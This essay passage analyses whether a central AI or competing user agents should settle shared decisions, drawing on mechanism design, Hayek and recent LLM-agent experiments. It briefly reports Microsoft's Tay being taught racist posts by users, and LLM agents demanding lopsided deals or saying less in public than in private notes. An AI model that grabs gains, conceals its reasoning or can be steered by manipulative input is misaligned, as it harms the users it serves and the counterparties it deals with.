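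Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, show that when people can't opt out, a vote can be enough for even a large group to decide on a shared project. In their model, each person places either a high or a low value on the project. The group goes ahead if enough people vote yes, and can then draw lots to decide who pays.

On the street with the noise barrier, the council could hold a vote and charge every resident 0.25 if a majority said yes. About three-quarters would be in favour, so the street would almost certainly get its barrier, but the other quarter would pay more than the barrier is worth to them. Ledyard and Palfrey found that voluntary agreement fails except when everyone is known to value the project at more than an equal share of the cost. If every resident were known to value the barrier at 0.30 or more, for example, they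 could all agree to pay 0.25.

### How a central AI can copy bargaining

These proofs cover every possible form of bargaining because they rely on the *revelation principle*. For any bargaining procedure in an *equilibrium*, where each person's strategy is a best response to everyone else's, a central AI could privately ask people for their true preferences, work out what they would have done in the bargaining, and carry out the result. Nobody would gain by lying to the AI. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain that anyone with a reason to lie to it would already have had a reason to "lie to himself" in the original bargaining, which can't be true in an equilibrium.

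For the parking space, the AI would ask Ana and Chloe for their values and arrange a trade only if they differed by at least 15 euros in Ana's favour. The price would be

(Ana's value + Chloe's value + 30) / 3.

With values of 39 and 21, the price comes to 30 euros, the same as when they named shaded prices themselves. Both can now report their values honestly, because the AI does the shading for them.

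In theory, a central AI can do at least as well as any bargaining between agents. But if people are allowed to refuse its decision and there is no outside money, it can't do better than the best possible bargaining. It could build the noise barrier because it had the power to make people pay, and a council can have that power without any AI.

The principle also depends on conditions that real systems may not meet. People have to be able to tell the AI everything relevant without effort or expense, and to trust it with the lowest price they would accept. The operator has to keep to the announced rule, even if Ana's value is 33, Chloe's is 21 and the AI can see that it is rejecting a deal worth 12 euros. If people expected the operator to break the rule in such cases, they would start shading their reports again.

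Finally, the principle assumes that people play equilibrium strategies. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) shows that the principle fails if people reason only a few steps ahead about what others will do. Current AI agents may not play equilibrium strategies either. In Qian and colleagues' trading game, for example, language models sometimes gave up five chips to get one.

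### Learning from what people do

If people's reports are unreliable, an AI could watch how they act instead. Researchers at Berkeley have studied this with *multi-principal assistance games*, in which one AI helps several people and must learn what they want. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues presented an early version in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) and pointed out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies here too. If people's actions matter to them mainly as signals to the AI, they can choose misleading ones.

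Suppose an AI watches what temperature each of three housemates sets when home alone, and uses the average when they are all in. Chloe wants 19 degrees and knows that the others like 21 and 23. She can work out what to set when she is alone by multiplying 19 by three and subtracting the others' settings, which gives 57 − 44 = 13. If she sets the thermostat to 13, the average will be 19.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with the same main title as the earlier paper, uses essentially this calculation against a common method of learning from demonstrations. Their program finds the best misleading behaviour very quickly, so people can't count on manipulation being too hard to compute. The paper also describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught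 it to mix racist comments into its posts, partly by feeding it extreme material.

But Chloe has to sit in a room at 13 degrees to send her signal. If she is often home alone, that is a high price for a better temperature on the evenings when everyone is in. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism *collegial* if people get enough of their benefit from their own actions. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy under any rule, as long as

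β > M / γ.

Here β is how much people care about the direct results of their own actions compared with what the AI does later. M is the most an action can be worth to anyone, and γ is the least anyone loses by not taking their best action. When the condition holds, even the smallest pretence would lose a person more than they could gain from it.

Weaker consequences also help. Fickinger and colleagues considered three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random. If people only announced their votes, they could gain by lying for a third of all possible preferences. This fell to a ninth if they also had to live with the option they voted for, and cared about that as much as about the group's decision. Chloe would still gain by lying and voting for Y over the heat pump, because living with Y instead of Z would cost her only 2 euros, and making Y win is worth more than that to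 her.

Even honest actions, like votes, show which option people like best but not how strongly they prefer it. The early paper proves that an AI can keep making poor choices for this reason even when people act perfectly on their preferences. It proposes that the AI carry out a person's choice only if they haven't chosen it before, so that they work their way down their list and reveal a full ranking. With *m* options, the best possible total utility is then at most √(*m* log *m*) times what the AI achieves, up to a constant factor. This assumes that each person's utilities add up to the same amount, which is itself a judgement about how to compare people. The paper also notes that its problems are fairly simple. Deciding where to put a heat pump would not fit them well, since nobody can install one in each location for a trial month.

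### Telling an agent only part of the truth

People can also influence a decision by keeping quiet. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people who each have an AI representative. Each representative starts with a general estimate of what people prefer. The more its user reveals, the closer the estimate gets to that user's real preference, but explaining a preference takes effort. The group's decision is the average of what the two representatives say.

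For example, suppose the AI assumes by default that people like 20 degrees. With the cost of effort that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, the outcome depends on how similar the two users are:

| Ideal temperatures | How far each AI moves from 20 towards its user's ideal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 23 and 23 | two-thirds of the way | 22 |
| 23 and 17 | eight-ninths of the way | 20 |

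Two people who both want 23 degrees end up with 22, because each leaves some of the explaining to the other. When two people want different temperatures, each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the decision away from their ideal, and they end up exactly halfway between their ideals.

In the model, nobody reveals everything because the model assumes that doing so would take infinite effort. Users can withhold information but can't lie. The model shows that an agreement between agents can miss what everyone wants even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Compared with deciding in person, using representatives never reduces the pair's combined distance from their ideals and usually increases it. Using representatives can still be worthwhile if meeting takes a lot of time. One of the two users may even get a better result than in person if the other's representative does its job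 badly. Chen and colleagues did not test any of these results on people.

### Holdouts

A *holdout* is someone who refuses a deal that would benefit them because they hope for a better one. Holdouts are most dangerous when a project needs everyone's consent, as when Krier's developer has to satisfy every homeowner. Krier suggests several remedies.

Krier's bargaining club turns the owners' private minimums into one offer, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that honesty is then the best policy, because asking for more could prevent the deal and wouldn't increase anyone's payment.

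This works if the developer doesn't need every owner. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer needs only two of them. The club could pay the two cheapest owners $30,000 each, the price the third owner asked. Neither can raise that payment by asking for more.

But if the developer needs all three, the common price has to be at least 30, and the owner who asks for the most sets it. If the developer would pay up to 100 in total, any of the owners could ask for 33 and get it. A common price also blocks some good deals even when everyone is honest. If the owners' true minimums were 10, 20 and 40, a total of 70 would satisfy them all, but three payments of 40 would cost 120, which is more than the developer would pay. The club could pay each owner a different amount, but then they would all have a reason to exaggerate. With hundreds of owners who can each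 refuse, Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies, and no design of the club can avoid it.

Krier would therefore penalise people who keep naming very high prices. They could lose voting weight or pay a *Harberger-style tax*, a regular percentage of whatever price they state. Someone who claimed 10 million dollars to block a development would have to pay tax on that amount.

Such a tax does discourage high claims, but it is hard to set because no single rate makes every owner honest. Suppose an owner would really accept 40 thousand dollars, and the most a developer would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 thousand. Without a tax, the owner does best by asking for 70. A tax at rate *t*, due whether or not there is a deal, lowers the best asking price to 70 − 50*t*. At 10%, the owner still asks for 65, and it takes a rate of 60% to bring the price down to an honest 40. But at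 60%, an owner whose true minimum was 80 would ask for only 60, and might have to accept a deal at a loss.

The tax also makes participation involuntary. An owner who honestly values the view has to pay every year to keep it, even though they never asked anyone to build next door.

Krier's other remedy is to make owners who block a project reimburse the people who lose out as a result. Like a VCG charge, this makes people pay for changing the decision at others' expense. But unlike with a VCG charge, the money would go to the people who lost out, so they would have the same reason as Chloe to exaggerate their losses.

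## What each arrangement needs to know

Even people with no reason to lie can only report what they know and can put into words. Chloe may sleep badly whenever a truck idles in the street but never connect this with heat pumps, so she wouldn't mention it to an AI that asked her about pumps. If much of the relevant information is like this, a system that tries to gather all the facts in one place will miss a lot.

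### Knowledge that is hard to collect

The best-known version of this argument is in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that the facts needed to find the best use of resources are scattered among many people, each of whom has only a small part. If a single mind had them all, finding the best use would be a matter of pure logic. He accepted that a panel of experts might assemble the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty.

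A central office can't easily collect local knowledge through statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Local conditions also keep changing. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide.

Those people still need to fit their choices in with everyone else's, and he thought prices gave them enough information to do so. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, although hardly any of them know why it has become scarce.

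By this standard, choosing a place for a heat pump is easy for a central AI. It has to question three or four people once, and the answer will hold for years. Running the pump is closer to Hayek's problem, since the best temperature this evening depends on who is home, who has a cold and whether a window is open.

People also use *tacit* knowledge, which they can't put into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and their past meetings, but she couldn't list these cues. The essay concedes that AI has learned some tacit skills, such as driving, but argues that reading people is different, partly because somebody has to decide what to record before a model can learn from it.

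Users' agents have this problem too. Chloe's agent may spend more time with her than a central AI would, and she may tell it more, but only Chloe is the person on the spot, so her agent still has to learn what she can't explain.

### When AI favours the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model when AI would overturn Hayek's conclusion. Two managers each run a local business, such as a café, and both work with a headquarters. Everyone can make efforts that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The model compares headquarters owning both businesses with each manager owning one. Ownership determines what people could earn if they stopped working together, and therefore how much they expect to gain from their efforts.

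The result depends on two numbers:

- λ (lambda) measures the benefit of coordination. It is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only that manager's café.
- α (alpha) measures local autonomy. It is the fraction of the value of that effort, with one café and headquarters, that the manager could achieve without headquarters.

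Central ownership is more efficient if

λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from the way the model divides the proceeds. It imagines the three parties joining in a random order and gives each the value that they add on joining, averaged over all the orders. A manager joins before headquarters half the time, joins when only headquarters is there a sixth of the time, and joins last a third of the time. Suppose a little more effort adds *v* when the manager works with headquarters and one café. The manager's incentives in the first two cases are:

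| Owner of the cafés | Before headquarters (1/2) | With headquarters only (1/6) |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 0 | λ*v* |
| Managers | α*v* | *v* |

The last third is the same under both kinds of ownership. Central ownership therefore gives the manager a stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.5, λ has to be more than 2.5. If managers can achieve nothing alone, any benefit from coordination is enough. Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even if λ is somewhat lower than this.

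Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point about local knowledge. Suppose a café is worthless without knowledge of its neighbourhood that only its manager can have. When headquarters works with one manager, owning the other café brings no benefit, because neither of them knows how to run it. The λ in the table then becomes 1, and local ownership is always better because it still gives managers a fallback.

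AI weakens this second result by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can use. It can read old records, learn skills from recordings of experts, and find patterns that nobody had noticed. Once the knowledge can move, the original condition applies again. AI also helps headquarters keep track of more businesses. If it can handle only K out of N, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

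With 100 cafés and an α of 0.5, λ has to exceed about 15 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only about 1.5 if it can handle all 100.

Central computer systems were directing shops before modern AI. In the 1980s, one at Mrs. Fields Cookies told its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from roughly half to a third between 1977 and 2007. This decline fits the model, though cheaper transport or bulk buying could also explain it.

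Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe several forces that favor decentralized decisions. AI may lack data on rare situations and unusual tastes. A local system can react faster than a distant one. Even machines can't write contracts that cover every eventuality, so local agents may need authority to deal with surprises. Privacy and competition laws can prevent a company from pooling everyone's data, and people may want a human to make certain decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy if AI keeps improving.

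The model is about who owns businesses, and it applies only loosely to people who share a decision. It also assumes that the two managers can't cooperate without headquarters, whereas users' agents are supposed to cooperate directly. If Ana's and Chloe's agents can do that, a large λ is a reason to coordinate, but not necessarily through a central AI.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The Cosmos Institute essay replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that collecting knowledge isn't enough, because some of it doesn't exist until people act. Its example is the Walkman. Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. According to the essay, people wanted it partly because it existed, so no amount of earlier data would have revealed the demand. The prices that emerge from such ventures contain new knowledge.

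*When Trade Produces Knowledge* (2026) makes a related point about goods that people have to try before they can judge them. A sale produces information that neither the buyer nor the seller had before. If the seller asks too much, there is no sale and no one gets that information. It would also have helped later buyers, so the price of a first try can be too high for the common good.

This is a stronger argument for experimenting than for markets. No one knows how a pump will sound in Chloe's bedroom until someone runs one outside her window. Her agent could negotiate a trial week, but a central AI could also arrange one, and it might be more willing to pay for a trial that mainly helps other households. A central AI would have a harder time replacing Morita, who acted on a hunch that the available evidence contradicted.

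Markets also have to combine what people already know, and AI agents can only partly do this. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three AI traders private clues to a yes-or-no question. They traded a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Together, the clues determined the answer, so a market that worked well would have priced the correct answer at almost 1. The median price of the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions of the task, 0.73 in a harder version, and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest.

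In the hardest version, the traders had to reason about what others had concluded from still other traders' trades. Human subjects also struggle beyond two steps of such reasoning. Three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on everything except the hardest version, where they mostly set prices near 0.5 instead of making confident mistakes. Letting the agents post messages didn't help, and they usually said much less in public than in their private notes. A central AI could have read all the clues directly if the traders had handed them over.

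*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) finds that better trading models can make prices reveal less about newly discovered facts, but also make them more useful to people who can't analyse the public record as thoroughly.

Simulations that compare planners with markets have not settled which does better. In one simulation, from Fernández Salguero's *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), the planner's average welfare loss was only about a third of the market's. But according to the paper, the design favoured the planner. For example, the planner used data on what each industry needed from the others, and the firms in the market did not.

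### Counting links and messages

A central AI needs one link to each user, so 1,000 users need 1,000 links. If every user's agent must be able to talk to every other agent, they need one link per pair, or 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count each direction separately, which doubles that number, and treat the number of links as a reason to have a central hub.

The difference in the number of links matters only in large groups. Ana, Ben and Chloe need three links whether they use a central AI or negotiating agents. Even then, agents in a large group can use a hub that delivers messages without making decisions, and most of them will have no reason to talk to most of the others.

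In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) built a hub of this kind for personal agents and measured its traffic. One agent calls for proposals and the others reply with offers. With three calls, 5 agents sent 15 offers, 9 sent 27 and 12 sent 36. In a 12-hour run with 12 agents, the system handled 9,672 offers in 806 completed rounds, with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds.

Traffic grew in proportion to the number of agents because only one agent collected offers. If each of the 13 agents in the largest test had called for offers once, they would have received 13 × 12 = 156 offers in total. The agents were also simple scripts, so the delays don't include the time a language model would take to respond. Lorenzoni and colleagues conclude that stricter rules for accepting offers require more messages and time, but their two-hour runs don't support this. The strictest rule produced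 1,548 offers, fewer than the middle rule's 1,740, and was also faster.

### How much people have to say

The length of the messages can be a bigger obstacle than their number. Suppose Ana and Chloe are dividing a garage, a spare room and a garden shed. Each might value the garage and shed together at more than the sum of their separate values, so a full description of one person's preferences needs a figure for each of the seven combinations. With *L* items, it needs 2ᴸ − 1 figures, which is more than a billion for 30 items.

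*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that, in the worst case, even a clever series of questions can't avoid most of this. Any procedure that always finds the division with the highest total value has to reveal supporting prices, at which nobody would prefer to buy a different combination. These prices may differ from person to person.

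To see why, suppose Ana and Chloe exchange messages until an outsider reading them could be sure they have found the best division. The messages rule out some of the preferences each person might have. Because each person's messages depend only on her own preferences, the division must be best for every remaining combination of Ana's and Chloe's preferences.

For any other division, each person's price for switching is the most she could gain by switching to it, under any preferences consistent with the messages. The two prices can't add up to more than zero, because otherwise some combination of those preferences would make the other division better. So anyone who has read the messages can work out supporting prices.

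In the worst case, Ana's and Chloe's valuations add up to the same total for every division. The prices then have to match their valuations exactly, and the messages have to contain as much information as a full description of one person's preferences.

This limit applies even if everybody is honest and computing power is unlimited, because a better algorithm can't replace information it hasn't received. Some related problems, by contrast, have been shown to be hard to compute only on the assumption that P is not equal to NP, an unproven conjecture, and computers often handle practical cases of them well.

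Nisan and Segal calculate that dividing 40 items between two people could take about 16 gigabytes of messages, or 164 years of typing, just to guarantee a better result than giving everything to the highest bidder. AI agents could send that much data in 23 minutes over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. But for 60 items, the same formula gives almost four years on a connection ten times as fast. Long before that, the agents would run out of information their users could give them, since nobody has an opinion on every combination of 40 items.

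Communication is much easier if people's preferences have a simple structure. If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never makes people want less of another, one price per item is enough. If the items are identical, a few rounded figures are enough to get close to the best possible result. An AI that can predict which combinations someone cares about could also ask far fewer questions, though its predictions may be wrong.

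The limit applies equally to a central AI and to users' agents, because in both cases somebody has to convey the users' preferences. In a later chapter, Segal extends the result about prices to social decisions in general. By this result, a central AI that always found the best outcome would also have to discover prices, even if nobody paid them. Segal links the result to Hayek, who had already made the similar suggestion that even a single controlling mind would need to give every scarce resource a numerical value.

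### What agents do with more information

An agent needs to know its user's preferences, but this doesn't mean the other agents should know them too. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents should learn about one another by putting ten models through three games, each with three levels of information. In most tests, all the agents in a game were copies of the same model, and each agent had instructions to maximise its own gain.

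| Game | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in two goods | Own values | Also which good the other prefers | Also the other's exact values |
| Bargaining over one item | Own value or cost | Also whether a deal can benefit both | Also the other's exact figure |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | Own value or cost | Also how buyers rank by value and sellers by cost | Also everyone's exact figures |

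The researchers scored trade and auctions by what share of the largest possible total gain the agents achieved. They scored bargaining by the Nash product, scaled so that an equal split counts as 1 and no deal as 0. The table below shows how the scores of five of the models changed when the information went from coarse to full.

| Model | Trade | Bargaining, six messages | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
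| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% to 88.4% | 0.77 to 0.57 | 98.9% to 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% to 90.8% | 0.71 to 0.83 | Lower |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% to 85.6% | Higher | 93.6% to 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lower | Higher | 94.6% to 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Lower | 0.71 to 0.17 | 97.4% to 62.1% |

In trade, exact values helped some models find better exchanges but led others to demand more for themselves. In one pair of games between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the agents made the best possible trade, two units for two, when they had coarse information. With full information, one agent got two units for one, which increased its own gain but reduced the total gain by a quarter. GPT-6 Sol showed the same tendency on average. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to demand more for itself, full information raised that agent's gain by 11.1% of the largest possible total and lowered the other's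 by 22.5%.

Full information became more useful when there were more goods to trade. With ten goods, it improved the results of nine models and hardly changed those of GPT-6 Sol. There were so many possible exchanges that a ranking wasn't enough to find the good ones. Longer conversations could partly make up for missing information. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only their own values, raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased their gains by 30.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when they had full information.

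In six-message bargaining, full information improved the scores of seven models. Grok 4.7 had the worst result. Full information raised its agents' deal rate from 80% to 100%, but the deals were very unequal. Sellers got 98.7% of the gain if they made the first offer and 17.4% if the buyer did. Most other models split the gain more evenly when they had time for several offers.

The clearest result came from auctions, where full information reduced the total gain for nine of the ten models. Each agent named one price and could not revise it. Suppose a seller's cost is 20 and a buyer's value is 80. If both know this, the buyer may bid 40, hoping for a bargain, while the seller asks for 60, and they lose a deal that would have gained them 60 in total. The auction deals failed because agents that knew each other's values tried to take too much, whereas in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theory deals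 fail because the parties don't have this information.

The researchers also paired different models with each other. Full information worsened results for all six pairings in auctions, but its effects in trade and bargaining depended on the models and the market. So no single level of disclosure is best. The prompts may have encouraged hard bargaining, since the researchers told agents in the trade market that equal gains were not an objective. The main tests also used low reasoning effort, and every agent had its user's exact values, which real agents rarely have.

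In 30 of the two-good markets, Erdogan and colleagues had four models trade either directly or through a *mediator*, another copy of the same model that proposed a trade to maximise the total gain. The trade went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it. For all four models, direct negotiation worked better with coarse information than with full information. The mediator did best with full information, coming close to the largest possible gain. With less information, direct negotiation beat the mediator, probably because the agents could learn from each other during the conversation while the mediator had to guess.

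This suggests giving exact figures to a mediator and keeping them from the other side. But the mediator also had a different goal, prompts and procedure, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from who held the information.

### What others can find out

A central AI holds everyone's preferences in one place, so a single leak could expose them all, but users don't need to see one another's preferences. When each user has their own agent, that agent knows one person well, but the other agents learn something from every offer it makes or refuses. This can leave its user with a worse deal. When Erdogan and colleagues gave exact figures only to the buyers in an auction, the sellers' share of the gain fell for all four models tested.

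The agents may also be less separate than they seem. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all use agents from the same company, that company may be able to read all three sets of instructions, much as the operator of a central AI could. How the company might use them raises questions of loyalty as well as privacy.

The simplest protection is to ask users for less information. An agent can find out whether Chloe would accept the pump by her window for 40 euros a month by asking a yes-or-no question, without learning that the pump would cost her 20. Lorenzoni and colleagues designed LLM-X to require consent for each negotiation and remove sensitive details from messages, although it also keeps logs for later audits.

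A group can even add up its figures without anyone revealing them, through a technique called *secure multi-party computation*. For option X, each person splits their figure into three random-looking parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part held by Ana | Part held by Ben | Part held by Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's 60 | 115 | -72 | 17 |
| Ben's 10 | -40 | 81 | -31 |
| Chloe's -20 | 33 | -95 | 42 |
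| Total | 108 | -86 | 28 |

Each person announces only the total of the parts they hold. The three totals add up to 50, the correct sum for X, but nobody has seen anyone else's original figure. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so the separate parts reveal nothing about the original figures. More complex versions can compare the options and reveal only the winner. The group then gets the same decision a central AI would make, without having to trust any single system with its preferences.

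The result can still reveal people's private figures. If Ana and Ben share their figures, which add up to 70, they can subtract that sum from the total of 50 and discover Chloe's loss of 20. The truthful mechanism for Chloe's parking space has the same weakness. If Ana's value is 39 and the price is 30, she can use the price formula to work out Chloe's value of 21, however well the system protects its calculations.

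*Differential privacy* deals with this by adding randomness to the result. It guarantees that changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. In a city of a million people, planners can publish average heating preferences this way with little loss of accuracy. But in a house of three, the AI would have to almost ignore each person's preferences to hide them that well. If the limit were about 10%, and the AI would otherwise choose X half the time, even a desperate objection from Chloe could reduce that only to about 45%.

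## Accountability and loyalty

The better a system hides people's figures, the harder it is for those people to check how it used them. People who have to live with a decision may want accountability as well as privacy. A decision-maker is *accountable* to people if they can demand reasons, inspect the record, get the decision reversed and sanction whoever is responsible. The two arrangements distribute these powers differently.

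| Power | Central AI | Users' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Demand reasons | From the operator | Each user from their own agent |
| Inspect the record | One log | A separate log for each agent |
| Reverse the decision | The operator or a court | Each user, by refusing the deal; later, all the parties together or a court |
| Sanction | The operator | The company whose agent failed its user |

Auditors can check a central AI's decisions in one place. If it chooses X and Chloe loses 20 euros a month, she can use one log to see what everyone reported, how much weight each person got and why X won. But anyone who wants to influence decisions also has just one system to target. X beats Y by only 50 to 44, so an installer who earns more from Y would just need the operator to overstate Y's value by 7 euros a month. The same bias could affect thousands of households before anybody compared their results.

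When agents bargain, nobody is responsible for the combined result because each agent answers only to its own user. If the agents choose Y, Dev loses 30 euros a month, but all three can show that they did what their users wanted. Dev can complain to the household or perhaps sue it, but nobody was responsible for weighing Dev's loss against the others' gains. Small harms can also add up. If forty households each agree on a pump that hums slightly, the street may become unpleasant although no single deal did much damage. To find out how this happened, a council would have to piece together the logs of all forty households' agents.

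### Rules that users cannot check

An operator may announce a good rule and then not follow it. In a *sealed second-price auction*, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This is the VCG mechanism for a single item. It is truthful because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win, but not what they pay if they do.

If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60. But the operator can claim that the second bid was 95 and collect an extra 35. The winner has seen only her own bid, so she can't tell that the claim is false. If she suspects this, she will bid less than 100, so even an honest operator loses the benefit of a rule meant to encourage truthful bids.

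Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction *credible* if the operator does best by following the rules, even when it could cheat in any way that no single bidder would detect. They cite a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, including lots where the next bid was considerably lower. They proved that an auction designed to raise as much money as possible can have any two of the following properties, but not all three:

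| Auction | One sealed bid each | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price (the winner pays their own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending (the price rises until one bidder is left) | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the operator has nothing to lie about, because the winner pays her own bid and knows what it was. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value they can safely bid. Suppose an ascending auction has two bidders and one drops out at 60. The operator could invent a rival to push the price up, but it doesn't know that the remaining bidder would pay 100. She might quit at 61, leaving no sale. If the auction started from the right minimum price, the operator would lose more on average from failed sales than it would gain from higher prices.

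The proof assumes that the operator talks to each bidder privately, that only the winner pays, and that bidders' values are independent and follow the same known pattern. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) adds that a seller with private information can also cheat by manipulating the timing or the minimum price. In that case, only the ascending auction remains credible among the standard auctions. This auction takes many rounds, so it is too slow for online advertisements that have to sell in milliseconds, but agents bidding for a household could get through the rounds quickly.

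A central AI that uses a truthful mechanism has the same weakness as the second-price auction, because what each person pays depends on what the others reported. In the example of Chloe's parking space, Ana's value is 39 euros, Chloe's is 21, and the rule sets a price of 30. The operator could tell Ana that the price is 31, which would be correct if Chloe's value were 24, and tell Chloe that it is 29, which would be correct if Ana's value were 36. Neither would notice anything wrong, and the operator would keep the difference of 2 euros a month.

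Agents that make offers to each other directly avoid this problem. It comes back if a platform carries their messages, since the platform could quote Ana a higher price than Chloe asked for. Agents can prevent this by digitally signing their offers.

### Proving that the operator kept its word

The simplest remedy is for everyone to reveal their figures at the same time. Ana, Ben and Chloe could write theirs on slips of paper and turn them over together. Akbarpour and Li note that the problem disappears if bidders announce their bids publicly and simultaneously. However, Chloe may not want the others to know the lowest amount she would accept.

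Cryptography offers a middle way. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope that its owner can't alter and others can't open. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, use it as follows:

1. Each bidder sends the operator a commitment to a bid, and the operator forwards all the commitments to everyone.
2. Each bidder then opens their commitment, and the operator forwards the opened bids to everyone.
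3. Everyone can check the winner and the price.

The operator can no longer change a bid of 60 to 95, but it can invent bidders. Suppose it adds commitments to fake bids of 70, 80, 90 and 110. When the real bids turn out to be 100 and 60, it opens the first three fake bids and pretends the fourth bidder has vanished. The winner then pays 90 instead of 60.

Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine anyone who doesn't open a commitment, and the winner receives the money. With a fine of 40, the operator would lose 10 by this trick. It could still plant fake bids and open them all, but that has the same effect as raising the minimum price, which was already at its most profitable level.

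A large enough fine always exists if the probability of very high values falls at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. If a few bidders might pay enormous sums, there may be no fine that works. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) covers nearly all of these cases with an auction that can take more rounds. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) examines what changes if bidders can post messages that everyone sees, instead of relying on the operator to forward them.

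These results don't transfer easily to a shared house. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), the method of fines extends to some sales with several winners, but it stops being credible when the restrictions on who can win together become more complicated. A shared heat pump isn't sold to the highest bidder. The operator may also care more about which pump is chosen than about money, for example because it has a contract with the maker of pump X.

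Commitments can also conceal the rule itself. A household might give Ben's comfort extra weight because of an illness that he doesn't want to discuss. The usual way to keep such a rule secret and still hold the operator to it is to show it to a trusted third party. But the third party might leak it, as in a story about the poet Goethe retold in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023). Goethe gave his lawyer the lowest price he would accept for a poem and asked his publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that.

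Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. The operator commits to a rule and proves that it has certain properties, for instance that nobody gains by lying or is worse off taking part than staying out. After people report their preferences, the operator announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the rule. The guarantee assumes that certain computing problems are too hard to solve in practice, an assumption that secure websites also rely on.

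Such a proof works very well in place of inspecting the record, but it does little to explain the decision. Chloe could be certain that the AI applied its rule and still not know why she lost or whether the rule was sensible. And if the AI misunderstood her and entered her loss as 5 euros instead of 20, the proof would show that the calculation was correct but not that the number was wrong.

### Power in one place

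Somebody also has to choose the rule. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate, argues that a central authority would be dangerous even if an AI solved Hayek's problem by collecting all the data and doing all the calculations that markets do now. He gives the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. If this is right, better information can make a central planner more harmful.

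Defenders of a central AI can answer that Stalin's victims had none of the four powers. A central AI for an apartment block would operate under courts that its operator doesn't control, and the residents could replace it. This answer is convincing for the apartment block but becomes less so as the system grows, because an AI that allocated a whole country's food and energy would have leverage over the judges and legislators who were supposed to restrain it. Parson's safeguards for Max, such as independent review and a legislature that sets some of the weights, would need protection from Max's operator.

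The best reply comes from Acemoglu's own essay, which he wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model. He points out that a few large companies were already centralizing information and that a large share of humanity might get its information from the same model. The same could happen with users' agents. If two or three companies supplied everybody's agents, they could influence millions of deals without anyone putting them in charge of the economy. This influence might be harder to spot than bias in a central AI because the logs would be scattered.

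Acemoglu still prefers decentralization but thinks it may now require regulation, whereas Hayek's followers used Hayek's argument to oppose regulation. For users' agents, regulation could include a right to switch providers and transfer one's instructions. Acemoglu's objection therefore counts heavily against a central AI for a country, but it supports bargaining only if people have a real choice of agents.

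### Agents under pressure

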